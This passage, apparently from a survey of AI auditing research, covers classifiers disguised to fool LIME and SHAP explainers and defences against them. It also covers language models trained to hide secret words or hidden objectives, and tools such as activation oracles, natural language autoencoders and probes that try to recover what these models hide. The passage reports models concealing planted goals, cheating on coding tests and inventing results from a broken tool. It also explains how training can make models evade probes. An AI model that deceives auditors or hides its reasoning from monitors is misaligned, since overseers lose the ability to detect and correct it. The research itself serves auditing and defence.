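The auditor first collects real cases, preferably ones the bank did not use for training, and obtains the target's decision on each. Nine-tenths of them serve as a reference set. For any further case, real or artificial, the auditor finds the 15 most similar reference cases and divides them into those with the same decision as the new case and those with the opposite one. Let d(same) be the distance to the farthest neighbour in the first group and d(other) the distance to the farthest in the second. The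 score is

s = d(other) / (d(other) + d(same))

An empty group counts as infinitely far away. If the target refused all 15 neighbours of a made-up applicant, s is 1 when it refuses her too and 0 when it approves her. If the refused neighbours are up to a distance of 2 away and the approved ones up to 3, s is 0.6 for a refusal and 0.4 for an approval.

The auditor then scores the remaining tenth of the real cases and a large number of the explainer's artificial ones, and compares the two distributions. Carmichael and Scheirer measure the difference between the areas under the two cumulative curves. For scores between 0 and 1, this is the same as the average score on real cases minus the average on artificial ones. A large gap suggests a disguise. They found these gaps, with two values where they tried both one and two random columns:

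| Data set | LIME, no disguise | LIME, disguise | SHAP, no disguise | SHAP, disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the disguised classifiers from the others. That range is much wider than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.01. With LIME, the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a range no wider than the variation between runs. If that variation is roughly normally distributed, the undisguised COMPAS classifier would show a larger gap than a disguised Communities and Crime classifier in about a quarter of comparisons. LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even an undisguised target produces odd outputs for them.

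A separate threshold for each data set would help, because every disguise widened the gap. To set one, the auditor would need to know what gap to expect from an undisguised model, and could perhaps find out by training a few such models on the same kind of data.

### Recovering the hidden feature

The second algorithm, CAD-Defend, repairs the explanation. It scores every artificial copy in the same way before the explainer uses it, discards those whose decision doesn't fit their real neighbours, and generates new ones until the explainer has as many as it needs. LIME or SHAP then runs as usual.

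The filter works because the target gives the same answer as the biased rule would on most of the copies that remain. A linear model fitted to those copies will recover the biased rule, even if the target used the harmless rule for some of them. The explainer then, in effect, describes the target's decisions about real people.

With the filter, race or gender returned to the top of the explanations in most of the experiments. On COMPAS, LIME's ranking score rose from 0.23 to 0.30 and from 0.10 to 0.31, compared with 0.31 with no disguise. The one partial failure was on Communities and Crime, with LIME and one random column, where the filter brought the sensitive feature back only to second place. The filter can also do harm, as it lowered LIME's score from 0.21 to 0.16 on the same data with no disguise.

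The main drawback is the number of queries. If one copy in five passes the filter, LIME needs about 25,000 queries to explain one decision. Detection takes fewer, because the gap becomes stable after about 1,000 artificial queries, and on COMPAS the scoring worked almost as well with a tenth of the reference data. But the auditor needs real cases, which can be expensive to collect. Carmichael and Scheirer also advise spreading the queries out and mixing those about different applicants, so that the bank doesn't notice a burst of near-identical applications.

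The experiments did not include a bank that disguises its model only occasionally, which would be harder to catch. The models tested were also simple rules. A complicated but honest model may reverse its decision over a small difference between two applicants, and this method would treat that reversal as an anomaly.

Other researchers tried to make the artificial inputs more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer mention a variant of SHAP that draws on people similar to the applicant, a variant of LIME with constraints that experts write by hand, and an explainer that preserves the shape of the data when it changes inputs. All three reduced the classifiers' ability to mislead the explainers.

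### The same weakness in image explanations

Researchers had already found that explanations of image classifiers could be manipulated. Many of these explanations use the gradient to highlight the parts of a picture that matter most. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed pictures so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice and the network's output stayed almost the same, but the highlighted regions changed completely. In one case, these regions spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the model instead of the pictures. They acknowledged an obvious objection, that the new explanation might correctly describe a model that now works differently.

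The two kinds of manipulation have related causes. Many networks are *piecewise linear*: their output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this shape is why the small changes to pictures are effective. Crossing a crease hardly changes the output but can change the slope abruptly. Limiting how fast the slope can change would prevent this, and the same limit makes gradient explanations informative in the analysis by Günther and colleagues.

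For altered models, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, found the cause in the data. Real pictures fill only a thin surface, or *manifold*, in the space of all possible pixel values. Training on real pictures determines how the output changes along this surface, but the slope in directions that lead away from it can be almost anything. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in real data. The model f = x₁ then gives the same output on every real case as

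f = (1 − c)·x₁ + c·x₂

for any number c. The slopes of the first model are 1 and 0. With c = 1 they become 0 and 1, so all the credit moves to the other feature, although no real output has changed. This also answers the objection to Heo, Joo and Moon in part, because a model can get a new explanation without treating any real case differently.

The remedy is to keep only the part of the slope that runs along the surface. In the example, this gives ½ and ½ whatever the value of c. But someone must first estimate the surface from data, and the explanation doesn't distinguish between two features that always move together. This may not satisfy an auditor if x₁ is race and x₂ is postcode.

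*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends much the same for LIME and SHAP, namely to keep the queries close to realistic data.

### When the provider and the recipient want different things

A bank may not need to disguise its model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank would like an explanation that she can't contest. They argue that the bank can usually find such an explanation by making choices that each look reasonable.

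Whoever provides an explanation can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. For one person in a census data set, four standard methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction. On the German Credit data set, each client had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, so a bank could pick the one it preferred. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. The most worrying case is a breast-cancer data set, where the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of one trained on random labels.

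In the four-cell loan table, changing only the reference data can reduce the SHAP value for race to zero. Compared with the whole population, the high-income applicant from group B gets −0.175 for race and +0.225 for income. If the bank compares her only with other members of group B, their average score is 0.3 and race is the same for all of them, so SHAP gives 0 for race and +0.2 for income. The model hasn't changed and the arithmetic is correct. The bank could even defend its choice by saying that it compares her with similar applicants.

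Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so no test can tell the applicant which of these explanations is true. An outside examiner could at least check that an explanation is consistent with the model, but only by querying the model. An examiner who can do that may as well test the model's decisions directly and ignore the explanations. Yadav and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about anchor explanations supplied by a bank that may lie.

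The rules planted in Slack's classifiers depended on a single feature, so a simple table of real COMPAS decisions by race would have exposed the bias. But a direct test like this requires the examiner to suspect a particular feature, and an explainer can draw attention to one that nobody had thought of. If the examiner also runs the explainer, the bank can no longer choose the method, settings or reference data, but it still controls the model. Carmichael and Scheirer add that even an untrustworthy explainer can be useful, because its queries can reveal that a model is behaving differently under inspection.

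The usual reply to the wider argument is that post-hoc explanations remain useful to a developer debugging her own model, and Bordt and colleagues agree. A developer who wants to know why her model refuses so many nurses, for example, has no reason to mislead herself. She can run several methods, investigate suspicious results and change the model to test her conclusions. A bad explanation would waste some of her time, but a refused applicant who relied on one might lose her case.

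Artificial inputs remain a problem even when nobody intends to mislead. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes data set so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a model on it. LIME and SHAP still gave age some importance. This may be the right answer for a developer, since the model may well respond to age, but it would mislead a scientist using the explanation to learn about diabetes.

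### Defences and proofs since 2025

By late 2026, researchers had several defences that work against the original disguise, but had tested them mostly on that disguise or close copies of it. Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanation stayed above 0.8 on their accuracy measure until the target's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. They did not test it against a classifier designed to mislead the combination, and they say this limits the comparison. Multiplying also has the drawback of giving zero overall to any feature that either method scores as zero.

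*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes AXE, a score for grading explanations after they are produced. In a repeat of Slack's experiment, the correct explanation always scored higher than the manipulated ones.

Rawal and colleagues make the most radical change, which is to send no artificial inputs at all. Their method, Rule of Thumb, needs only a log of real cases and the target's decisions. It fits one simple model to the whole log:

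C(x) ≈ F( Σ f(j, xⱼ) + G )

C(x) is the target's decision, G is the best guess about someone we know nothing about, and f(j, xⱼ) is how much the guess should change once we know that feature j has the value xⱼ. The terms f(j, xⱼ) are the explanation. F turns the sum into a probability where necessary. The program hides random features during training so that the sum gives a reasonable guess from any subset of the features.

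A disguise that works only on artificial inputs can't affect this method. In each of the ten experiments where LIME and SHAP did so badly, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first for more than 89% of cases, and in six of the experiments it did so for all cases. But Rawal and colleagues were testing their own method, and the problem was easy because a feature that determines the decision also predicts it very well. A model that gives race a small weight among many other features would be a harder test.

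Rule of Thumb also differs from SHAP because it measures how well a feature predicts the decision, whether or not the target model uses that feature. In the earlier example of a model that scores only by postcode, interventional SHAP gave race exactly 0. If training hides each feature half the time and minimises squared error, Rule of Thumb gives the same applicant about −0.10 for race and −0.16 for postcode. A regulator concerned about unequal outcomes might prefer these values, but would be wrong to conclude from them that the model uses the race field.

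Outsiders can often get only a log of a model's decisions. They usually train a *mimic*, a substitute model that imitates those decisions, and run SHAP on that. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, using five mimics with accuracies between 69% and 72%. SHAP's list of important features changed with the mimic, so Amazon could have disputed the audit by proposing a different mimic. Applying Rule of Thumb directly to the scraped rankings also showed that Amazon's own brands mattered most. In addition, it showed that whether Amazon was the seller mattered, which the explanations of the mimics had not brought out. An audit like this relies on the log being genuine and complete, a condition that scraped rankings meet better than a file the company supplies.

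Verifiable explanations address another part of the problem, the bank's freedom to choose how its explanations are computed. In *ExpProof*, LIME's settings are either public or part of the bank's commitment to its weights. The bank also can't redraw LIME's random copies until it gets a convenient result, because the draw depends on one number the bank has committed to and another that the customer sends. To save time, the proof doesn't repeat LIME's regression, but checks that the solution the bank supplies is close enough to the best possible one.

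A proof took at most about a minute and a half to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and it fitted into 13 kilobytes. These figures are for very small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, and for 300 copies per explanation, where LIME normally uses 5,000. A variant that first searches for the nearest point at which the decision changes, so that the copies don't all receive the same answer, took almost five minutes. These figures can't be applied to large language models.

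*ExpProof* does not protect against a disguised model. The disguise is part of the weights, so the bank can commit to them, run LIME on them as promised and send the refused applicant a valid proof of a misleading explanation. The paper suggests a possible remedy in cryptographic proofs of training, which would let outsiders verify how the bank trained the model. Other researchers are developing such proofs, but *ExpProof* does not include one.

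## Experiments with language models trained to hide something

A language model can mislead an auditor through its statements as well as its decisions. If the bank's engineers train their model to deny that it infers applicants' race, it will deny this however the auditor words the question. But a model that uses race to set a score must compute something about race to do so, and a probe or a verbalizer may find evidence of this in the activations.

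Researchers test this on model organisms, which here are models they have trained to hide a secret. In the simplest kind, the secret is a single word. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that researchers then have an exact answer to whether the model is hiding something it has learned, which they rarely have in a real audit.

### Secrets that activation oracles recovered

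Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to three kinds of secret, in models that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had built. Twenty copies of Google's Gemma 2 played the party game Taboo, each giving hints about one word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. Other copies had learned the user's gender from their training examples. They gave answers that suited that gender but denied knowing it, much like a loan model that uses race and denies it. For the third kind of secret, models built on Meta's larger Llama 3.3 received an extra instruction in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters and digits, and followed it without revealing it.

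The experimenters demanded the secret from the target, which gave a harmless reply. They then gave the oracle the target's activations from that demand and asked it one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle had trained only on activations from the original models, not from the copies that had secrets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how an oracle trained further on a secret-keeping target can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

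The oracle named the Taboo word in 21% of attempts, while the best earlier method that reads activations named it in 4%. The oracle recovered the extra instruction in 59% of attempts, compared with 52%, and gave the right gender in 97%, where random guessing would be right about half the time. So reading these models' activations revealed some of what they hid in their replies.

The models also revealed the secret in some of the text they wrote. The best method that needs no activations was to have the target model write the user's next message instead of its own, starting from the words "The secret is". This beat the oracle on one of the three secrets. The models had learned to keep the secret when replying as an assistant, and both the oracle and this simpler method got around that restriction.

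An auditor could not have relied on the oracle for the Taboo word, since about four in five answers were wrong and they came with no indication of uncertainty. The experimenters also wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that worked better on separate prompts with known answers, which a real auditor would not have. Anyone who has the prompt can also decode Base64 without an explainer.

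In a fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues gave six models a secret habit by training them on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They asked each model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and gave the oracle the difference. Another language model used the oracle's answers to guess what the training had been about. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the field, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. An older method that compares activations did equally well. Five of the six models behaved normally outside their field, so a higher score may not have been possible.

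NLAs can also recover hidden words without a leading question. Training a new verbalizer for every fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit, so *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested existing verbalizers, unchanged, on twelve copies of four base models, each fine-tuned to hide a word. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. This repetition helps an auditor because a word that recurs in descriptions of unrelated passages is unlikely to be a stray guess.

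Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap in a model that nobody had trained to keep a secret. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. NLA descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". How often such phrases appeared varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

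### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

A hidden objective is harder to find than a hidden word, because the auditor has to connect many pieces of behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have such an objective. The objective concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

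The variant first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these preferences, which a user would notice only as odd habits, and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the earlier work on this target. It could talk to the target in every run. Depending on the run, it could also use an NLA, search the training data or use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation down into a weighted sum of learned features. To succeed, the auditor had to go beyond listing the target's habits and report the root cause, which was that the target knew these habits exploited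 documented errors in reward models.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate and ran the NLA over the answer. Some of the resulting descriptions linked the chocolate to known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

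An NLA still raised the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data. The auditor looked mainly in the later stages and often missed the documents containing the invented study, which were in the early data. When it could search only the early data, it found them almost at once by typing something like "reward model". Searching then worked well by itself, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits found in any of these settings. They helped mainly by connecting a habit to its cause.

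A win rate of 12% to 15% is more useful if the auditor can repeat the audit. If runs are independent, ten runs have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one win, compared with at most 26% at a rate below 3%. But the auditor would then have ten reports with different theories and would need other evidence to pick out the correct one, whereas the researchers already knew the answer for this target.

The grading also somewhat favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a rubric from an earlier study but added a clause because they thought the original gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change is reasonable, but it matters most for tools that supply such evidence.

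The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so it too had learned about the Oxford study. A mention of reward-model bias could therefore come partly from what the verbalizer itself had learned. An auditor can still treat the mention as evidence that the target has learned about the study, because the verbalizer got that knowledge from the target's weights. But the mention is much weaker evidence that the target used the knowledge when it wrote the recipe. Anthropic calls the test a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

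### Where the auditor has to look

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions still mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The earlier study had not found the feature in later layers either. This may be because the general idea is present early on, while later layers carry only what the model needs to write the next words. An auditor who started with the later layer would probably have found a list of odd habits but not their cause, and nobody can know beforehand which layer is right for an unfamiliar model.

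How well explainers recover hidden words also depends on which layer the activations come from. Karvonen and colleagues got better results for all three secrets with activations from halfway through the network than from three-quarters of the way through. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but on six word-hiding models it identified the word more reliably from an early layer's activations. They then built a version that receives activations from 28 layers at once, which recovered the words from these six models more often.

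The position in the text also matters. Descriptions mention a Taboo word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Averaging activations over several positions, so that reading long transcripts takes less compute, therefore makes the secret harder to detect. For the invented clerical results, however, averaging helped until the window became wider than the invented passage. *Telling FIBS* (2026) created a suitable position to read instead of searching for one. After a model denied its planted goal, the researchers asked whether it had answered truthfully, filled in "Yes" as its answer, and read the activations with a probe and an activation oracle.

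### Harder targets

Good results on one model organism may not carry over to the next. To test this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using either documents that describe the behaviour or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

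The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. With conversation alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Five tools that read or alter activations, including an activation oracle, changed its average success rate as follows:

| How the behaviour was planted | Imitation of discreet answers | Stricter training against confession |
|---|---|---|
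| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

One of the five tools in these averages lowered the success rate everywhere. It pushed the target's activations towards honesty, and the target often reported faults it did not have. Across all the models, it alone lowers the average of the five by about 2.6 points, so the losses on the harder targets may not apply to activation oracles. But no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the models with demonstrated behaviours and the stricter training.

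The best tools overall were text-based. They had another language model write many varied prompts for the target, and reached success rates of 52% to 58%. Oracles were nearly as good for some behaviours. For one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 14 with an oracle and 15 with the best text tools. When the behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers, no activation tool helped, while a text tool succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

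The experiment cannot show that the stricter training hid the behaviours from activation readers, because it measures whether the auditor reaches the right answer, which also depends on how well the auditor uses its tools. For example, the sparse autoencoder picked up features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

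### Why these successes give no guarantee

In all these experiments, the training penalised the target for what it wrote but did not reward it for changing how it represented the secret. The results therefore show how well explainers work on a target that was not trained to evade them. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, and that a fault acquired gradually in ordinary training could be more diffuse.

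Activations certainly leave room for concealment. A linear probe computes a score from the activation vector h:

s = w · h + b

If u is any vector at right angles to w, then w · u = 0, so the probe gives h + u exactly the same score as h. When h has 4,096 entries, the changes that the probe can't detect form a space of 4,095 dimensions.

Verbalizers have a similar limitation, because a short text cannot record every detail of thousands of numbers, so many different activations must share a description. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. If information about race accounts for 1% of the variance, an NLA can omit it and still reach 0.8.

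This doesn't prove that a target can always hide information. Its later layers still have to find and use the information, and a change that conceals race from the probe might also conceal it from them. Experiments are needed to test whether a model can keep the behaviour while hiding the information behind it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review by a researcher at the safety group Aether, reports that models trained to do this have lowered detection by some activation probes, while other probe designs remained effective.

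### Whether to train against an explainer

A developer could create this pressure without meaning to. Suppose the bank runs an NLA during training and lowers the model's reward whenever a description mentions race. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer using race or by using it in a way that the NLA does not describe. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made this argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

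An explainer that played no part in training can serve as a *held-out test* of the target model. Once the explainer has been used in training, a clean result may only mean that the target has learned to pass the test. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, considers this the strongest objection to training on internals, but he still wants researchers to study the technique. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but not on activations. Activations might also supply information that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched.

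Nanda expects the outcome to depend on which option is easier for the model. If it can earn a high reward honestly, the explainer only has to make cheating less attractive than honesty. If cheating is the only way to do well, training will keep pushing the model towards ways to evade the explainer. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar test, which is whether developers can say why the features their explainer relies on would survive training better than the misbehaviour. Its writer doubts that most could.

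The strongest reply comes from experiments, most of which the Aether review collects. It gives most weight to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, who start from how reinforcement learning updates a language model. In simplified form, the update follows

E[ (R(y) − λ · p(h)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Here y is an answer, R(y) its reward for the task, p(h) the probe's score, λ the size of the penalty and π(y) the probability that the model writes y. The gradient ∇ applies only to π(y). The update makes penalised answers rarer, but has no term that directly pushes the model to write the same answer with different activations. It can still indirectly push the model towards misleading answers that happen to score well on the probe.

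In coding tasks where the model could cheat, Taufeeque and colleagues found that this indirect pressure could produce either honest or evasive models. Honest models were much more likely when the penalty was large and training strongly pulled the model towards its original version. In all four models studied, when both were strong enough, the honest models solved as many tasks as models trained with no incentive to cheat. Cundy and Gleave (2025) similarly concluded in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector is accurate and the training keeps the model close to an honest one.

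In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting its own false claims. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the answers of the model being trained, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. The trained model, together with its probes, was 58% less likely to make things up, and the probes still worked on it after training.

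Taufeeque and colleagues found that training can make a probe less accurate even when the probe plays no part in the training. They trained models on a task that rewarded cheating, with no penalty from any probe, and then tested general deception probes. The probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random dishonest case above a random honest one, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models had also become more likely to call this form of cheating acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception.

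A new probe trained on labelled examples of this particular cheating still had an AUC of 1.00, so the information was still there, but finding it required those examples. A developer who suspects the cheating can collect them, but an auditor who has never heard of it would have to rely on the general probes, which did badly, including some trained afresh after the change. Keeping an explainer out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work at the end.

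Most of this evidence concerns probes. Nanda lists as an open question whether training against a probe would also damage activation oracles. He thinks that if the probe is frozen, developers could probably train another one afterwards. He is more worried about developers who keep retraining the probe, for example every 100 steps, because this could teach the model to avoid easily readable representations altogether. A commenter on his post expects training by reward to spoil other probes as well as the one in use, which is nearly the opposite of the review's conclusion.

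Both camps can accept a compromise in which developers train against some explainers and hold others back. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses this design, training a small model against one set of probes and testing it with another. The Aether review adds that the held-back explainers must be sufficiently different, because similar ones may fail together or miss the same things. An outside auditor has some advantage because the bank cannot train directly against a probe it has never seen. The advantage shrinks if the auditor's probe closely resembles one the bank has trained against.

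## Tests of whether a description comes from the target or from the explainer

If a verbalizer describes one of the loan model's activations as "applicant with unstable income", the auditor can't tell from the words alone whether the idea came from the target or from the verbalizer. Researchers have designed several tests to find out.

### The reporter problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem more than four years before the first NLA. In its example, a model predicts what a camera in a vault holding a diamond will show after a series of actions. An added part, the *reporter*, uses the model's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If a thief will take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one, the model must represent the tampering somehow to predict that picture, but it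 is difficult to get the reporter to mention it.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on simple scenes, where people can tell what happened and label the answers. Two very different reporters would do well on these. A *direct translator* converts the model's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person watching would believe, and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever the person would be right, so they have exactly the same training loss. They differ only when the person would be fooled, and nobody can reliably label those cases. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

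One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories an observer would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without describing it. A verbalizer that did this would give each applicant a different plausible but invented job history.

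This is a thought experiment about simplified models. It proves that ordinary training data can't separate the two reporters, but it doesn't establish which one training will produce. The observer that a verbalizer might imitate is a language model reading the same text, so experimenters can compare the verbalizer with that model.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues made this comparison for two methods. *Patchscopes* inserts one activation into a language model, usually without extra training, and has the model complete a prompt about it. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations from every position in a text. Activation oracles use the same design with a wider range of training tasks.

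Earlier researchers had tested both methods on general knowledge. The target reads a text that mentions the United States, for example, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues repeated the test with six kinds of question and added their text-only control as a baseline. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
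| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last even though the experimenters scored it generously. It produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer, and they counted it as correct if any of these answers contained the right word.

Both models encode the fact that Americans pay in dollars. If the activation conveys only "United States", the verbalizer can add "dollar" itself, whether or not the target represented the currency. The baseline therefore shows that we can't tell from these questions where an answer came from, but not that LIT made no use of the target's knowledge. On questions about athletes, LIT did beat the baseline for Llama 3.

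A second control tested whether the verbalizer could recover the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3. With activations from every position, this method also averaged 0.64. With a single activation, the rebuilt texts were worse and the best average was about 0.3. So LIT, at least, could have reached its score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

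### People whom only one model knows

A better test needs facts that the target was trained on and the verbalizer was not. Li and colleagues therefore created PersonaQA, a set of fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then asked the verbalizer about the target's activations.

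There are three versions. In the original, the facts fit the names, so someone with an Italian name might come from Italy and like pasta. In the shuffled version, the same facts belong to the wrong people. In the fantasy version, the names and the facts are both made up. Averaged over the six attributes, the Llama 3 results were:

| Method | Facts fit the names | Facts shuffled | Names and facts made up |
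|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Text only | 15% | 1% | 0% |

Shuffling the facts keeps every word familiar but stops the names from hinting at the right answers. If LIT had been reading the target's knowledge, its accuracy should have stayed about the same, but it fell almost to zero. The answers also matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones this target had learned, so the verbalizer was guessing from the names. Patchscopes got most of its 12% from sports and board games, where there are few possible answers and it has many attempts.

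In a loan audit, the auditor would attribute such guesses to the bank's model.

The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed by questioning the target that it had learned the made-up facts, but the activations they read may have held little of this knowledge. They later trained a probe on a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe was right about 25% of the time, only modestly better than picking one of ten answers at random.

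Training the verbalizer on the fantasy facts as well raised LIT's accuracy to 24% and that of Patchscopes to 35%. Accuracy may have risen because both models had now learned the same names, or because the verbalizer was answering from its own memory. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues used the trained verbalizer on an ordinary Llama 3 that had never been trained on the facts. A faithful verbalizer should have failed completely, because this target contained no information about the people in question. LIT was right 27% of the time and Patchscopes 37%, slightly more often than when the target had been trained on the facts. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a short list, but neither guesses nor the verbalizer's memories are evidence about the target.

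The experiments used models of about eight billion parameters and mostly tested question answering. Larger models may behave differently. More varied training has not solved the problem so far, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* notes that activation oracles also give few correct answers on PersonaQA.

Yet oracles do recover some secret words in the Taboo experiments. Without activations, the oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles in the calibration study did better than that. One difference is that the oracle already knows the word "moon" but doesn't know a made-up person's favourite made-up food. Verbalizers may be able to pass on a familiar concept from the target but not an unfamiliar fact.

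### Descriptions that beat the text

Bazzani and Mossing found a case where NLA descriptions did better than a text-only baseline. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays by non-native speakers, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's first language. They asked each question in 32 ways. In almost every case, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from a few NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

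This suggests that the model represents facts about a writer that it can't or won't report when asked, which gives auditors a good reason to look at activations. The comparison favours the NLA, though, because its verbalizer had extra training in describing texts that the baseline lacked. A text-only model with similar training might close part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, also did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions, so an auditor who only wanted to know about the writer would do best to give the text to a stronger model.

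### What an NLA learns from its first examples

An NLA's verbalizer starts by imitating summaries. For Anthropic's NLAs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked it to imagine what a language model reading each text must be "thinking about". They say that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. A description might therefore come from Opus 4.5's guesses rather than from the target or the verbalizer's own knowledge.

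In an initialization study cited by Lek and colleagues, researchers tested this in the summer of 2026 by changing Claude's guesses and training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on the results. In one version, every example ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line modeled on the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes uses some of them without helping the reconstructor.

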